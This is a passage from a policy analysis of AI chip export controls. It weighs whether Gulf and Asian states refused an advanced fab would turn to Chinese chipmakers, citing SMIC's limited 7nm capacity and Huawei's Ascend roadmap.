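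Opponents of tight controls often warn that countries refused by the West will turn to China. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), an opinion piece in a state newspaper, argues that broader American controls could lead more Asian economies to depend less on American technology, creating openings for Chinese chipmakers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the claim is worth testing against what Chinese companies could offer in 2026.

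Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers could not offer a plant like TSMC's. SMIC is China's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). A teardown of Huawei's newest phone processor found that SMIC was fitting transistors closer together, but that the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Inefficient chips use more electricity, but this matters less in the Gulf than in most places because energy there is cheap.

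*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of advanced production lines as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. In the third quarter, it earned 90.8% of its $3.19 billion revenue in China and 7.8% in the United States, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). The remaining 1.4%, or about $45 million, came from the rest of the world. SMIC had shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster.

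A country that is refused a fab could try to buy Chinese accelerators instead. Huawei plans to have its Ascend 960DT processor ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and to release a new generation every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). But a faster design schedule doesn't add production lines. The Emirates' 2025 import quota was two and a half times the most that BIS expected Huawei to make that year. Huawei has probably increased its output since then, but its Chinese customers would take most of it.

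Another flaw in the warning is that refusing to build a fab in a country does not mean refusing to sell it chips. The Emirates and India can buy Nvidia's processors on favourable terms without hosting an advanced plant, so they have little reason to switch to worse chips. A country that could get neither the chips nor a plant would have a much stronger motive to switch, which is a weakness of the Secure Chips Agreement as long as China stays outside it.

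China could be a more serious alternative for older chips, which its foundries already make in large quantities. A Chinese company could plausibly help a Gulf state build a 28-nanometre fab, but such a plant would hardly affect an agreement on advanced AI.

Chinese foundries might have spare capacity by the 2030s, when a TSMC fab agreed in 2027 would reach full production. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 and possibly longer for computing chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip development. Orders from rejected hosts would add little to that effect now, because SMIC already has more customers than it can serve, but they could matter once it needed new ones. If that happened, a government that had turned down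 a host in 2026 could reconsider, whereas it could not easily take back a fab.
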